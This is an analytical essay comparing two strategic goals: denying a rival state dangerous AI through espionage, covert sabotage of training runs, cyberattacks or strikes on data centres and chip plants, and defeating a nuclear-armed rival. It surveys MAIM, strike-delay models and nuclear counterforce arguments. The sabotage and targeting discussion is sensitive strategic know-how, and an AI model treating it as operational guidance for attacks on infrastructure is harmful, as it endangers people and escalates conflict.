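# Denying a rival dangerous AI and defeating it in war as separate strategic goals

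## The claim and the terms it uses

Denial means preventing or delaying a rival's acquisition of a capability, here dangerous AI, without trying to defeat the rival. Military defeat means leaving a rival unable or unwilling to resist, so that the winner can set the terms. Some strategists hold that denial requires far less than defeat, so a state could stop another major power from building dangerous AI even if it could not win a war against that power. The debate mostly concerns the United States and China, which lead the world in AI and both have nuclear weapons.

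"Dangerous AI" in this debate usually means superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other states have two reasons to fear it. Its owner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over every rival, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) counts both outcomes as threats to the survival of rival states. It also distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also overturn the nuclear balance.

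How much denial a state needs depends on whether it fears domination by a rival or loss of control over AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that superintelligence has no sharp threshold and that the gap between countries matters, so a China whose AI stayed nearly as good as America's would probably keep its standing. A state that fears domination therefore has to keep the gap small, and a modest delay might be enough. A delay helps prevent loss of control only if somebody uses the time to learn how to control such systems.

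American analysts now openly discuss intervention against rival AI projects. A paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang co-founded Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, recommends that American policymakers use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might intervene against a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level on a wide variety of tasks.

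### The claim as five premises

In its strongest form the claim runs as follows.

1. Dangerous AI depends on a few large, slow and visible inputs, above all specialised chips, the plants that make them, and the big data centres that house and power them.
2. Another state can disrupt those inputs.
3. The disruption leaves the rival's armed forces and government intact.
4. A rival that keeps its army, government and territory has less reason to fight to the end than one that faces conquest.
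5. The attacker therefore needs a smaller advantage than it would need to win a war. It must be able to reach and break certain things, and need not overcome everything the rival has.

The best evidence is for the claim that the inputs are concentrated. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay that reports a quantitative model of strikes on computing power, estimates that a few dozen sites hold most of a country's AI chips, and that at most about ten plants in the world make or package the most advanced chips. *Data Center Warfare*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, considers a future in which much economic activity depends on a few dozen "megacampuses". On visibility, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that rivals can probably observe and sabotage frontier projects quite well at present, because such projects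 require many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

It is more doubtful that data centres are slow to build. Hoover Institution (2026) analysts list among the limits on the AI race the supply of elite engineers, who number in the hundreds, the supply of electricians and other skilled workers who can build data centres, and the capacity of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion of investment in five years. None of these can be expanded quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay in starting operation would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. But it also contrasts countries that bring data centres online quickly with countries where projects wait in queues for permits and grid connections. Part of the slowness is therefore administrative, and a government that had just lost its largest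 data centres would have strong reason to waive the paperwork.

Claims that AI projects are easy to disrupt have been more confident than the evidence supports. Hendrycks and colleagues write of the "relative ease" of sabotaging an AI project, by means that range from covert cyberattack to a kinetic strike (physical destruction by missiles, bombs or drones). *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, by contrast, starts from the premise that nobody yet knows how practical such sabotage is.

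Delaney observes that AI infrastructure is closely linked to economic and military strength, so the victim may read an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended. The Modern War Institute article notes that most American and Chinese data centres will be inside their own countries' borders, which gives them some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. A missile aimed at one of these would hit the homeland of a nuclear power.

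The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which concerns motive and is therefore hard to measure. In its favour, *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* suggests that an attacker could present a small, decisive strike as a limited action and pair it with negotiations, making full retaliation harder for the victim to justify. Delaney argues that the United States could achieve most of its objectives in a world where both countries survive as significant powers, and so would have much to gain from a settlement. The objection is that a state would attack an AI project only if it believed that AI decides who dominates whom. A defender that believed the same would not regard its project as a small loss, so the premise holds only if the defender thinks far less is at stake than the attacker does.

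An attacker that wants only to deny its rival a dangerous AI may be willing to risk more than the defender. The attacker fears subjection, while the defender loses only its chance of supremacy if the attacker truly stops at denial, and people will usually risk more to avoid subjection than to gain supremacy. But the defender has to take the attacker's word that it will stop there and won't race ahead with its own AI in the meantime.

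### Training, running and stealing a model

A frontier training run is the long computation, on many specialised chips, that produces one of the most capable AI models. The model is a very large set of numbers called weights. The chips process batches of text or other data, compute the model's output, measure its error against the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this cycle an enormous number of times. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run so that they can resume from the last one if something breaks. Saved progress can therefore survive a strike that destroys the machines, provided a copy exists elsewhere.

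The main computation usually takes weeks or months. The data centre that runs it takes longer to build and needs cooling, fast connections between the chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments in Saudi Arabia and Oman are committing to sites of several gigawatts; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI, measured in chips or in operations. For a run of a given size the arithmetic is simple:

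time needed = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per day)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer plans a run on 100,000 chips for 100 days, or ten million chip-days. If an attack destroys three quarters of the chips at the start, the remaining 25,000 need 400 days. This delays the run by 300 days, unless replacement chips arrive sooner. If the developer's researchers meanwhile find a method that needs half as many operations, the run takes 200 days. For this reason, analysts often count effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Destroying chips reduces compute but does not remove researchers' knowledge of better algorithms.

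Training a model differs from running a finished one. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the AI race into compute, models and applications. Companies use chips to train models and then put the models to use. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, but serving millions of users, or running many copies at once as automated researchers, also takes many chips. An attack that stops a training run leaves existing models in operation wherever working chips remain. The developer may also respond by moving chips from serving customers to training.

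A state can also steal a model by copying its weights, which lets it skip the training run. Theft can undo denial, since a state that has lost its own data centres might acquire a rival's model instead. It can also make an attack unnecessary. Delaney argues that the leader may never gain a large lead if the country in second place can steal weights until late in the race. The thief still needs chips to run the stolen model, and Delaney doubts that China, with less compute, could compete on equal terms even with the same models.

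### Two meanings of denial

"Denial" has an older meaning in military theory that is easy to confuse with the one used here. In a 1960 paper and in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment, or threatening to punish an act, from deterrence by denial, which discourages the act by making it unlikely to succeed. Snyder had in mind armies that could block an enemy from taking territory, so the enemy would expect an invasion to fail and not attempt it.

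Schaub (2009) puts the difference in terms of expected value. A state that considers defying a threat compares what it expects from defiance with what it expects from compliance. In symbols, it complies if

p × B − C < V

where p is the chance that defiance succeeds, B the benefit if it does, C the cost of defiance and V the value of complying. A denial threat lowers the expected benefit, p × B. A punishment threat raises C. Applied to AI, a credible promise to wreck any large training run lowers p, because the run would probably never finish. A threat of trade sanctions or of bombing something unrelated to AI raises C and leaves the run itself alone.

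Both kinds of deterrence try to change a rival's decision. Denial in the sense of withholding a capability targets the rival's means, so it can work even if the rival government is not persuaded. In *Beyond deterrence*, Zilincik and Sweijs (2023) treat denial as a strategy in its own right, aimed at frustrating an adversary's military power. They sort its forms by time and place. A state can frustrate that power before it exists, on its way to the target, during the engagement, or afterwards by limiting the effect of the damage. Denying a rival dangerous AI belongs to the earliest stage, which they call "capability elimination". A state may also use the same forces for deterrence. If the threat fails to discourage the rival, the state can still carry out the denial, whereas punishment afterwards does not reverse the rival's gains.

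Capability elimination often takes the form of a preventive attack, made when the rival is not about to attack, to stop it from becoming more dangerous later. Zilincik and Sweijs count the American invasion of Iraq as an example, since its ostensible purpose was to keep Saddam Hussein from developing and using weapons of mass destruction. They call Israel's attack in 1967 preemptive instead, because Israel acted to avert a coordinated assault by its neighbours. A strike on a training run would ordinarily be preventive. The terms need care, though, because in Iraq the United States pursued denial by defeating the rival outright.

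### Brute force, coercion and limited aims

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. A state using brute force takes, holds or destroys something whatever its opponent wants. A state using coercion hurts its opponent, or threatens to, so that the opponent chooses to comply. Brute force achieves its aim through use, but the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because the opponent complies to avoid further pain. Coercion also requires an assurance as well as a threat, because the opponent must believe that complying will bring relief.

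Schelling gives the example of an unarmed fighter who can disable a man with blows, but to take him to jail needs a hold that hurts until the man walks there himself. Brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. An attacker can destroy a data centre without the rival's collaboration, but needs it to keep the rival from building another. To get it, the attacker has to turn to compellence, the use of threats or force to make a rival stop or undo something it is already doing. Denial by force alone therefore lasts only as long as the damage. The same missile can be used for brute force or compellence, and Schelling remarked that the difference lies as often in the intent as in the instrument, so the government under attack has to guess the attacker's intent.

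A state fights for a limited aim when it wants something short of the enemy's complete submission. Raiding is an old example. In the wars that Zilincik and Sweijs describe, raiders entered enemy territory to eliminate resources, with no plan to control the land. A limited aim can still require a large effort. In 1847 the United States captured Mexico City, though it had not set out to abolish Mexico. In Schelling's account, it then traded the capital for everything it wanted from the war.

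Schelling argued that nuclear weapons changed when restraint has to come in a war. Many earlier wars ended once one army had beaten the other, before the victor had used its full power against the civilian population. Nuclear weapons allow a state to devastate an enemy without first beating its army, so any restraint must come during the war itself. An attacker trying to deny a rival dangerous AI may be able to hit data centres without first defeating the rival's forces, but the rival can also hurt the attacker without first defeating it. A rival with a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate, can still do this whatever happens to its data centres.

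### Three ways the claim can fail

The delay may be too short, because the rival can build new data centres, concentrate its surviving chips on one project and improve its algorithms. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates that kinetic attacks would likely cause a delay of about one to five years. Whether that is enough depends on what the attacker can do with the time. A state that strikes without a plan for using it may face the same decision again, against a better-prepared opponent.

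The attack may also lead to escalation, which is the growth of a conflict in intensity, geographic scope or aims. The attacker does not control escalation alone, because the rival chooses how to respond. Delaney lists the fear of fierce retaliation among the main reasons China might hold back from strikes on American soil, even if it expected an American superintelligence to disempower it. If a limited strike leads to general war, the attacker needs the military advantage that, according to the claim, it could do without.

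Restraint may have to be enforced forever. Denial leaves the rival its government, engineers and knowledge, which makes it easier than conquest but also lets the rival rebuild. Israeli strategists describe their long conflict with Hamas as "mowing the grass": they strike when the group has rearmed, expect it to rearm again, and do not seek a final victory. Hamas has no nuclear weapons, but an attacker that had to strike a nuclear power every few years would risk general war each time, so it would eventually need to persuade the rival to stop of its own accord.

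## What defeating a nuclear-armed rival requires, and what stopping its AI project requires

To defeat a nuclear-armed rival, a state would first have to overcome the rival's second-strike capability, because winning on the battlefield does not remove the threat of retaliation. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) say this threat was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. A side that attacked could expect the other to destroy it in return.

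The same threat protects weak nuclear powers from strong ones. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this point on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on what Russian leaders care about most. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries still cannot make it do much against its will. Winter-Levy argues that between nuclear powers, the side willing to run the higher risk tends to prevail, and that states will run high risks to protect their territory and the survival of their governments.

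Lalwani names three ways to break a second-strike capability: destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the command systems that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that stop whatever the rival launches. Missile submarines make the first very hard. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they run so quietly that they have sometimes collided underwater. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Russia and China also mount missiles on trucks, which crews can hide in tunnels or under netting and surround with cheap decoys.

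Nuclear command systems have many backups. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers in other countries are 700 metres underground. Even cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if an attack has destroyed the country. American officials are discussing a missile defence system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Winter-Levy thinks it might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal as large as Russia's.

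*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the attacker's problem into a formula. A disarming strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where π is the chance of destroying the arsenal before the rival can use it, D the damage the rival does if the strike fails, and I the up-front cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that D is 100 and I is 1. At even odds the prize must be worth 102. At a 90 per cent chance of success it must be worth about 12, and at 99 per cent about 2. The attacker therefore needs to know whether its chance is 90 or 99 per cent, and it has no good way to find out, since nobody can rehearse an attack on every submarine and launcher of a major power.

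### What AI would have to change

A counterforce strike is an attack on a rival's nuclear forces. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, concludes that AI could indirectly make one succeed. An attacker needs sensors, interceptors and guidance systems that use known technology but cost too much or take too long to build in the necessary numbers. AI could remove that limit by doing most of the research, design and production work, even if it weren't superintelligent.

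To defeat a nuclear-armed rival, an attacker would have to succeed at three things together. It would have to delay or confuse the rival's warning system long enough to prevent a launch while the attack is on its way. It would have to find and destroy, or otherwise neutralise, most of the forces that would normally survive, above all the submarines. And its missile defences would have to stop what remains. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version, because most weapons then sit at known sites and only a few submarines are at sea. A rival on alert would already have dispersed its launchers.

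Pimpale draws on a 2006 study in which the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that even a surprise American first strike on Russia would need 2,890 warheads to hit 799 targets. That count covers only fixed targets and assumes Russia is on low alert. For defence, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Pimpale's scheme calls for thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in orbit.

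Whether anyone could build such a defence depends on its cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, that ratio would reverse. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

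The company accounts Pimpale cites support a cost reduction smaller than tenfold. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take 21 to 22 per cent. Producing and launching the rockets takes the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by roughly half to two thirds. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper components and production. Pimpale thinks that is possible because testing and design make up most of the price of specialised parts, but this is a forecast about factories that don't exist yet.

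Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to acquire a disarming capability, and that only the United States and China could try. A rival that noticed the preparations could expand its arsenal or raise its alert level. The leading country might build the capability in secret, to strike before the rival adapts, or build it openly and hope the rival gives in without a war.

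Some people doubt that such a strike will become possible, arguing that weapons are easy to hide. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, many countermeasures need no advanced technology, so a state far behind in AI could still protect enough weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports a related argument by Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that AI may help a state deceive its enemies more than it helps them see, and so leave deterrence in place.

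The counter-argument, made in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, is that military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to keep their deterrents safe, but automated weapons research could change that. OpenAI illustrates this with undersea sensing. If AI made progress in the field ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have gained a century of progress at the old rate. The last of twelve planned American missile submarines would go to sea facing sensors fifty years more advanced than any its designers expected in its lifetime. Winter-Levy concedes that very fast progress could make one side's arsenal vulnerable for a time. The danger is greatest if the advance is in analysing data that a state already collects, because the rival would see nothing new to respond to.

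Analysts also disagree about how much of an arsenal an attacker must destroy. Pimpale reports that the Pentagon put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads in 2025. Destroying 95 per cent of them would leave 30, and destroying 99 per cent would leave six. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think such differences matter little, because even a few warheads would bring disaster. But American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, the ability to destroy only part of an arsenal has some value, and a rival has reason to fear it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the mere impression that an adversary can find a country's weapons might be enough to undermine deterrence.

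### Aschenbrenner's lead argument

The best-known claim that AI would bring outright military victory comes from *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had prepared its defences. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

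The claim that a lead of years in AI could match a lead of decades in military technology depends on an assumed rate of progress. Aschenbrenner expected billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military development into less than a decade. At ten times the ordinary pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's 20 or 30, but a lead of one year would equal only ten. In 2026 Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months, which at the same pace equals about six years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner also allowed for a faster case, in which AI improved itself so quickly that roughly human-level systems would be only a few months behind far superior ones.

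*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019) reached a similar figure from history. Kokotajlo judged that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, the same advantage takes between about four months and three years to build up. He answered the usual objection, that no single project can out-invent everybody else combined, by arguing that a project that keeps its own discoveries secret can also use everything that others publish. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home and failed, but he thought an AI project would leak less than a whole economy. He put the chance of a single project gaining the ability to dominate at 30 per cent or more.

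Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War comparison is limited evidence about defeating a nuclear-armed rival. Aschenbrenner answered that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrents too, with sensors that find submarines, swarms of tiny drones that disable missiles on the ground, and robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Pimpale later examined roughly these tasks. On Pimpale's estimate of two to five years, a country with the better AI would still have much to build before it could use that AI against an arsenal.

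Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to advance faster than armed forces can adopt it, because the forces must test new systems, rewrite doctrine and persuade a leader to trust the systems. They also question whether technical superiority brings political control. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps to bring about the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner's essay describes. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the essay's forecasts for specific dates, finds them more accurate on computing and energy than on politics.

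### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues, writing in March 2025, agreed with much of this view of the stakes but drew the opposite conclusion about how states should behave. They argue that if superintelligence could give one state control over all the others, the others will act before it is built. Their main example is an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a commission advising Congress had recommended. The project would gather the country's best chips and researchers at a remote site that satellites could see and missiles could reach. They argue that China would disable the project rather than let the United States dominate China or risk the United States losing control of the AI.

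*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder of possible attacks on a rival's AI project. The first is espionage, through which intelligence services learn what the project is doing. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim may not know that anyone interfered. The paper cites Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment, as a precedent. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, followed by kinetic strikes, which the paper says states will probably not need. The last stage is broader hostilities, including attacks on many data centres and threats against things unrelated to AI.

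The paper argues that a state that tried to protect its project would fail. No existing defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be close to impossible. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else the builder values. Insiders and hackers would remain a danger throughout. The delay may deter a government more than the expense. Several hundred billion dollars is a small part of the $9 trillion that the Hoover Institution analysts had in mind for five years of AI investment, but a government that believes it is in a race cannot easily spare several years.

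*Superintelligence Strategy* therefore concludes that MAIM is "the default". A state that tries for a monopoly on superintelligence must expect sabotage if any rival finds the project too dangerous. This requires a shared understanding of the situation but no treaty. The expected result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, in the way that mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other, restrained the arms race. MAIM would exist alongside the nuclear standoff.

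They do not expect the stalemate to look after itself. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to limit their defences so that both stayed vulnerable. The corresponding step for AI would be an understanding that nobody fortifies data centres. They also want governments to:

- explain in advance which actions belong to which rung of the ladder, so that a rival does not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war;
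- improve their means of cyberattack, so that they have less need of missiles;
- build large data centres far from cities;
- keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes;
- accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

The standoff is supposed to last only until such inspections let states develop more capable AI without provoking an attack.

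The word "default" covers two predictions, that rivals will want to stop a leading project and that they will be able to. The paper's case for the first is more convincing. Pimpale examined the second from the weaker side's point of view. He thinks cyberattacks could cause a useful delay but probably could not stop a leader permanently, and that a well-protected laboratory might be nearly immune. Missile strikes would probably work, but they would almost certainly give the victim grounds for war. To deter a rival's project, a government must therefore convince the rival either that its hackers can beat the rival's defences or that it will accept the danger of bombing. Critics of MAIM add that states may not agree on which projects deserve an attack, and that a state may respond to a limited attack by escalating.

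### The two tasks compared

The table compares disarming a nuclear power with stopping its AI project. Disarming stands in for defeat because, if the rival keeps a second-strike capability, the attacker cannot dictate terms on matters over which the rival would use it.

| Measure | Disarming a nuclear-armed rival | Stopping its AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | 799 fixed points in Russia in the 2006 estimate, plus submarines at sea | A few dozen sites for most of a country's AI chips; possibly one site for a single training run |
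| Share to put out of action | Nearly all, apart from what missile defences can stop | Enough to keep the rival from finishing, or from getting far ahead |
| Duration | Minutes or hours, after two to five years of preparation | Possibly brief, but repeated whenever the rival rebuilds |
| Tolerance for failure | Almost none, with no chance to rehearse | Considerable, since the attacker can try again, though against a warned opponent |
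| Nuclear forces | The attacker must neutralise them | The attacker can leave them alone, and they can retaliate |
| Who could do it | The United States or China, with a large AI lead | Any state able to get inside the project or hit it |

Stopping a rival's AI project involves far fewer targets than defeating a nuclear-armed rival. Based on the figure for chips in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, the target list for denial is perhaps a twentieth as long as the list for Russia in 2006. Unlike submarines, data centres also stay in one place.

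A more important difference is the share of the target that an attacker must destroy. If it destroys 80 per cent of a rival's AI chips, training a frontier model on the rest takes about five times as long. If it destroys 80 per cent of the rival's warheads, the rival will probably use the rest to destroy it. Pimpale notes that a state worried about falling behind only has to keep the gap from growing so large that the leader's AI widens it further on its own, which doesn't require stopping AI progress altogether.

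Denial is less lasting than a successful disarming strike. A rival that lost its data centres could rebuild them, whereas a disarmed rival would have nothing left to threaten with, and the contest would be over. Denial also has to happen early, because bombing data centres doesn't remove the satellites and interceptors a rival has already used its AI to build. A late attack may also leave the most dangerous systems running, because the rival has already trained them. Pimpale suspects that by the time a state feels threatened enough to bomb, it will usually be too late.

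An attacker can normally survive a failed attempt at sabotage but may not survive a failed disarming strike. However, if the victim of covert sabotage cannot tell it from an ordinary fault, the attacker may find it hard to tell whether the sabotage worked, and could rely on a delay that never happened.

The last row has the largest consequence, because a state that could never defeat a stronger rival might still be able to deny it dangerous AI. Since Russia has no significant AI industry, Pimpale treats it only as a possible victim of an AI-enabled first strike. But Russia has capable intelligence services, long-range missiles and a large nuclear arsenal, and it doesn't need advanced AI to damage a rival's data centre. China would be in the same position if the United States pulled far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this when they say that a single alarmed rival is enough to endanger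 a project.

The weaker state could consider such an attack partly because it has its own nuclear arsenal. The arsenal forces the leading state to limit its response to the loss of a data centre. Otherwise, a leading state with much stronger conventional forces could invade or bomb at will. A country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally could perhaps carry out the same sabotage, but it would have much less protection from retaliation and would have to depend on secrecy.

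The weaker side's ability to attack may not last. The missile defences that could stop the remains of a nuclear arsenal could also stop missiles aimed at data centres, and the leading state's AI would presumably strengthen that state's computer security. A state that counts on being able to sabotage a stronger rival's AI project would therefore have to decide early whether to do it, when it knows least about how dangerous the project is.

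### The arsenal that stays in place

Leaving the rival's nuclear forces alone is what makes denial cheaper than victory. It also means that an attack can succeed completely and still bring nuclear retaliation. In the formula for a disarming strike, the damage D falls on the attacker only if the strike fails. An attacker that destroys an AI project is exposed to D either way. If p is the chance of stopping the project and r the chance that the rival responds with nuclear weapons, the attack pays only if its benefit exceeds

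(I + r × D) ÷ p

With the same invented figures for cost and damage and a 70 per cent chance of success, the benefit of stopping the project must be worth about 3 to justify the attempt if the risk of nuclear retaliation is 1 per cent. If the risk is 20 per cent, the benefit must be worth 30, far more than a disarming strike with a 90 per cent chance of success would require. At that 20 per cent risk, raising the chance of stopping the project from 70 per cent to certainty lowers the required benefit only from 30 to 21. Misjudging how the rival will react is therefore a more serious problem for denial than a moderate chance of technical failure.

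History partly supports a low estimate of r. States with nuclear weapons have accepted serious losses without using them, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The United States could accept those defeats because neither war threatened its territory or government. An AI project on home soil that leaders regard as the key to national survival resembles what Winter-Levy calls a state's core interests, for which it will take nuclear risks. Even a rival that valued its project less would have a strong incentive to claim that the project was vital.

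How strongly a state wants to deny its rival dangerous AI also depends on how AI affects nuclear deterrence. In the version of their article published by LawAI, Goldstein and Salib write that if deterrence survives the arrival of AGI, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and that if it does not survive, states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. If deterrence survives, a state with a secure arsenal has less need to attack its rival's data centres, because the rival's AI cannot force it to surrender. If deterrence will fail, the state has a strong reason to attack, and it must do so while its own arsenal still protects it. Governments will probably not know which outcome to expect. Winter-Levy points out that leaders know what nuclear war looks like but have only vague ideas about life after another state wins the AI race, which should make them hesitate to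 risk nuclear war to prevent that win.

Even if nuclear deterrence holds, a state has two reasons to stop a rival's AI project. A rival with much better AI might gain the "subnuclear dominance" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe and use it in disputes too small to justify nuclear war. The rival could also lose control of a superintelligence, which would endanger everyone and which nuclear deterrence could not prevent.

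### What a leader would do with its lead

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that anyone has a plan for turning better AI into lasting superiority. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks supporters of the race what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. China would then know that AGI was possible, have much to copy or steal, and start a national effort to catch up. Gwern suggests that the United States could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, share the technology to buy China off, or enjoy a year of fast economic growth and then lose its advantage.

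The United States faced a similar choice after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and its experience shows that a country can lose a seemingly decisive advantage because it is unwilling to use it. Gwern recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow at once, which might have preserved the monopoly, but the country was never going to do it. Winter-Levy thinks American leaders held back because they did not expect the public to tolerate a surprise nuclear attack and did not want to be the aggressor in another war. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

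Some supporters of a lead have said how it could be used. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to use theirs to impose safety rules on the rest of the world, and to give up perhaps six months of it for safety research at a critical moment. Kokotajlo thought that a project powerful enough to take over the world might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI. Imposing safety rules and enforcing a ban would both require the leader to stop other countries from building what it has already built, as would the first two items on Gwern's list.

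A leader that wanted full military superiority would also need to deny its rivals dangerous AI. Gwern puts the leader's lead at one or two years, while Pimpale estimates that turning a sufficient lead into the ability to disarm a rival would take two to five years. Unless its AI improved fast enough to widen the lead on its own, the leader would have to hold its rivals back for the remaining years, while they still had their nuclear weapons.

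## How much delay destroying computing power buys

The earlier estimate that attacking a rival's data centres could delay it by one to five years comes from a 2026 model of strikes on American and Chinese computing power. Its author calls that range a ballpark.

### How the strike model works

The model starts from the effective compute a developer would need to train a dangerous system. It uses thresholds from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including one for AI that outperforms human AI researchers and one for superintelligence. The delay is how much later a country reaches a threshold after an attack than it would have in peace.

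The estimate of how fast the world's AI compute will grow comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean. Each country's share, and how its chips are spread among sites, come from public data on large chip clusters. Another model, also from the AI Futures Project, estimates how fast algorithms improve for a given amount of compute. Algorithmic progress depends on compute because researchers use chips to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that design experiments. Removing the destroyed chips from the forecast and recalculating the dates gives the estimated delay.

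Data on China are sparse. The author used estimates of chip supply and demand that give China about 14 per cent of the world's AI compute. The author lowered this to 9 per cent for the date of the strike, assuming that the United States would partly close off legal imports, smuggling and the rental of chips abroad. Even if the United States held all the other 86 per cent, a successful attack that destroyed nine tenths of it would leave the country with less compute than China.

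The smallest attacks in the model hit either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. Destroying between 50 and 90 per cent of a country's installed compute hardly changes the date at which it reaches superintelligence, because each year's new chips add more compute than the year before. Attacking the plants that make and package the most advanced chips would probably remove more than 90 per cent of future compute for years, and the longest delay it causes is nearly ten times the longest from attacking data centres. This attack becomes less effective as the rival nears superintelligence, because the rival has by then installed most of the chips it needs. An attack by China on America's suppliers would also badly damage China's own build-out, which relies heavily on legal and illegal chip imports.

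A medium attack hits both data centres and the supply chain. This raises the maximum delay only slightly, but it keeps the attack effective later, because a rival that has lost its installed chips depends more on new ones. In the largest attack, the attacker also keeps destroying 90 per cent of the compute that comes online each month. The damaged plants make few chips, and most of those are destroyed once they reach a data centre.

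In these scenarios, no attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. The upper part of the one-to-five-year range therefore applies to earlier attacks, when governments would have less evidence of danger. The author expects even a conservative plan to involve several dozen targets, some of which the attacker could disable only by hitting several buildings separately. The author thinks a Chinese attack on the United States would be almost infeasible, because China would have more targets to hit and its armed forces would be less able to reach them.

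All these results assume that the defending government keeps racing to develop AI despite the sabotage and spends whatever it must to keep new data centres on their original schedule. The author admits that investors and insurers would be reluctant to finance buildings that an enemy might bomb, and it is unclear whether the state would pay instead.

### A simpler calculation

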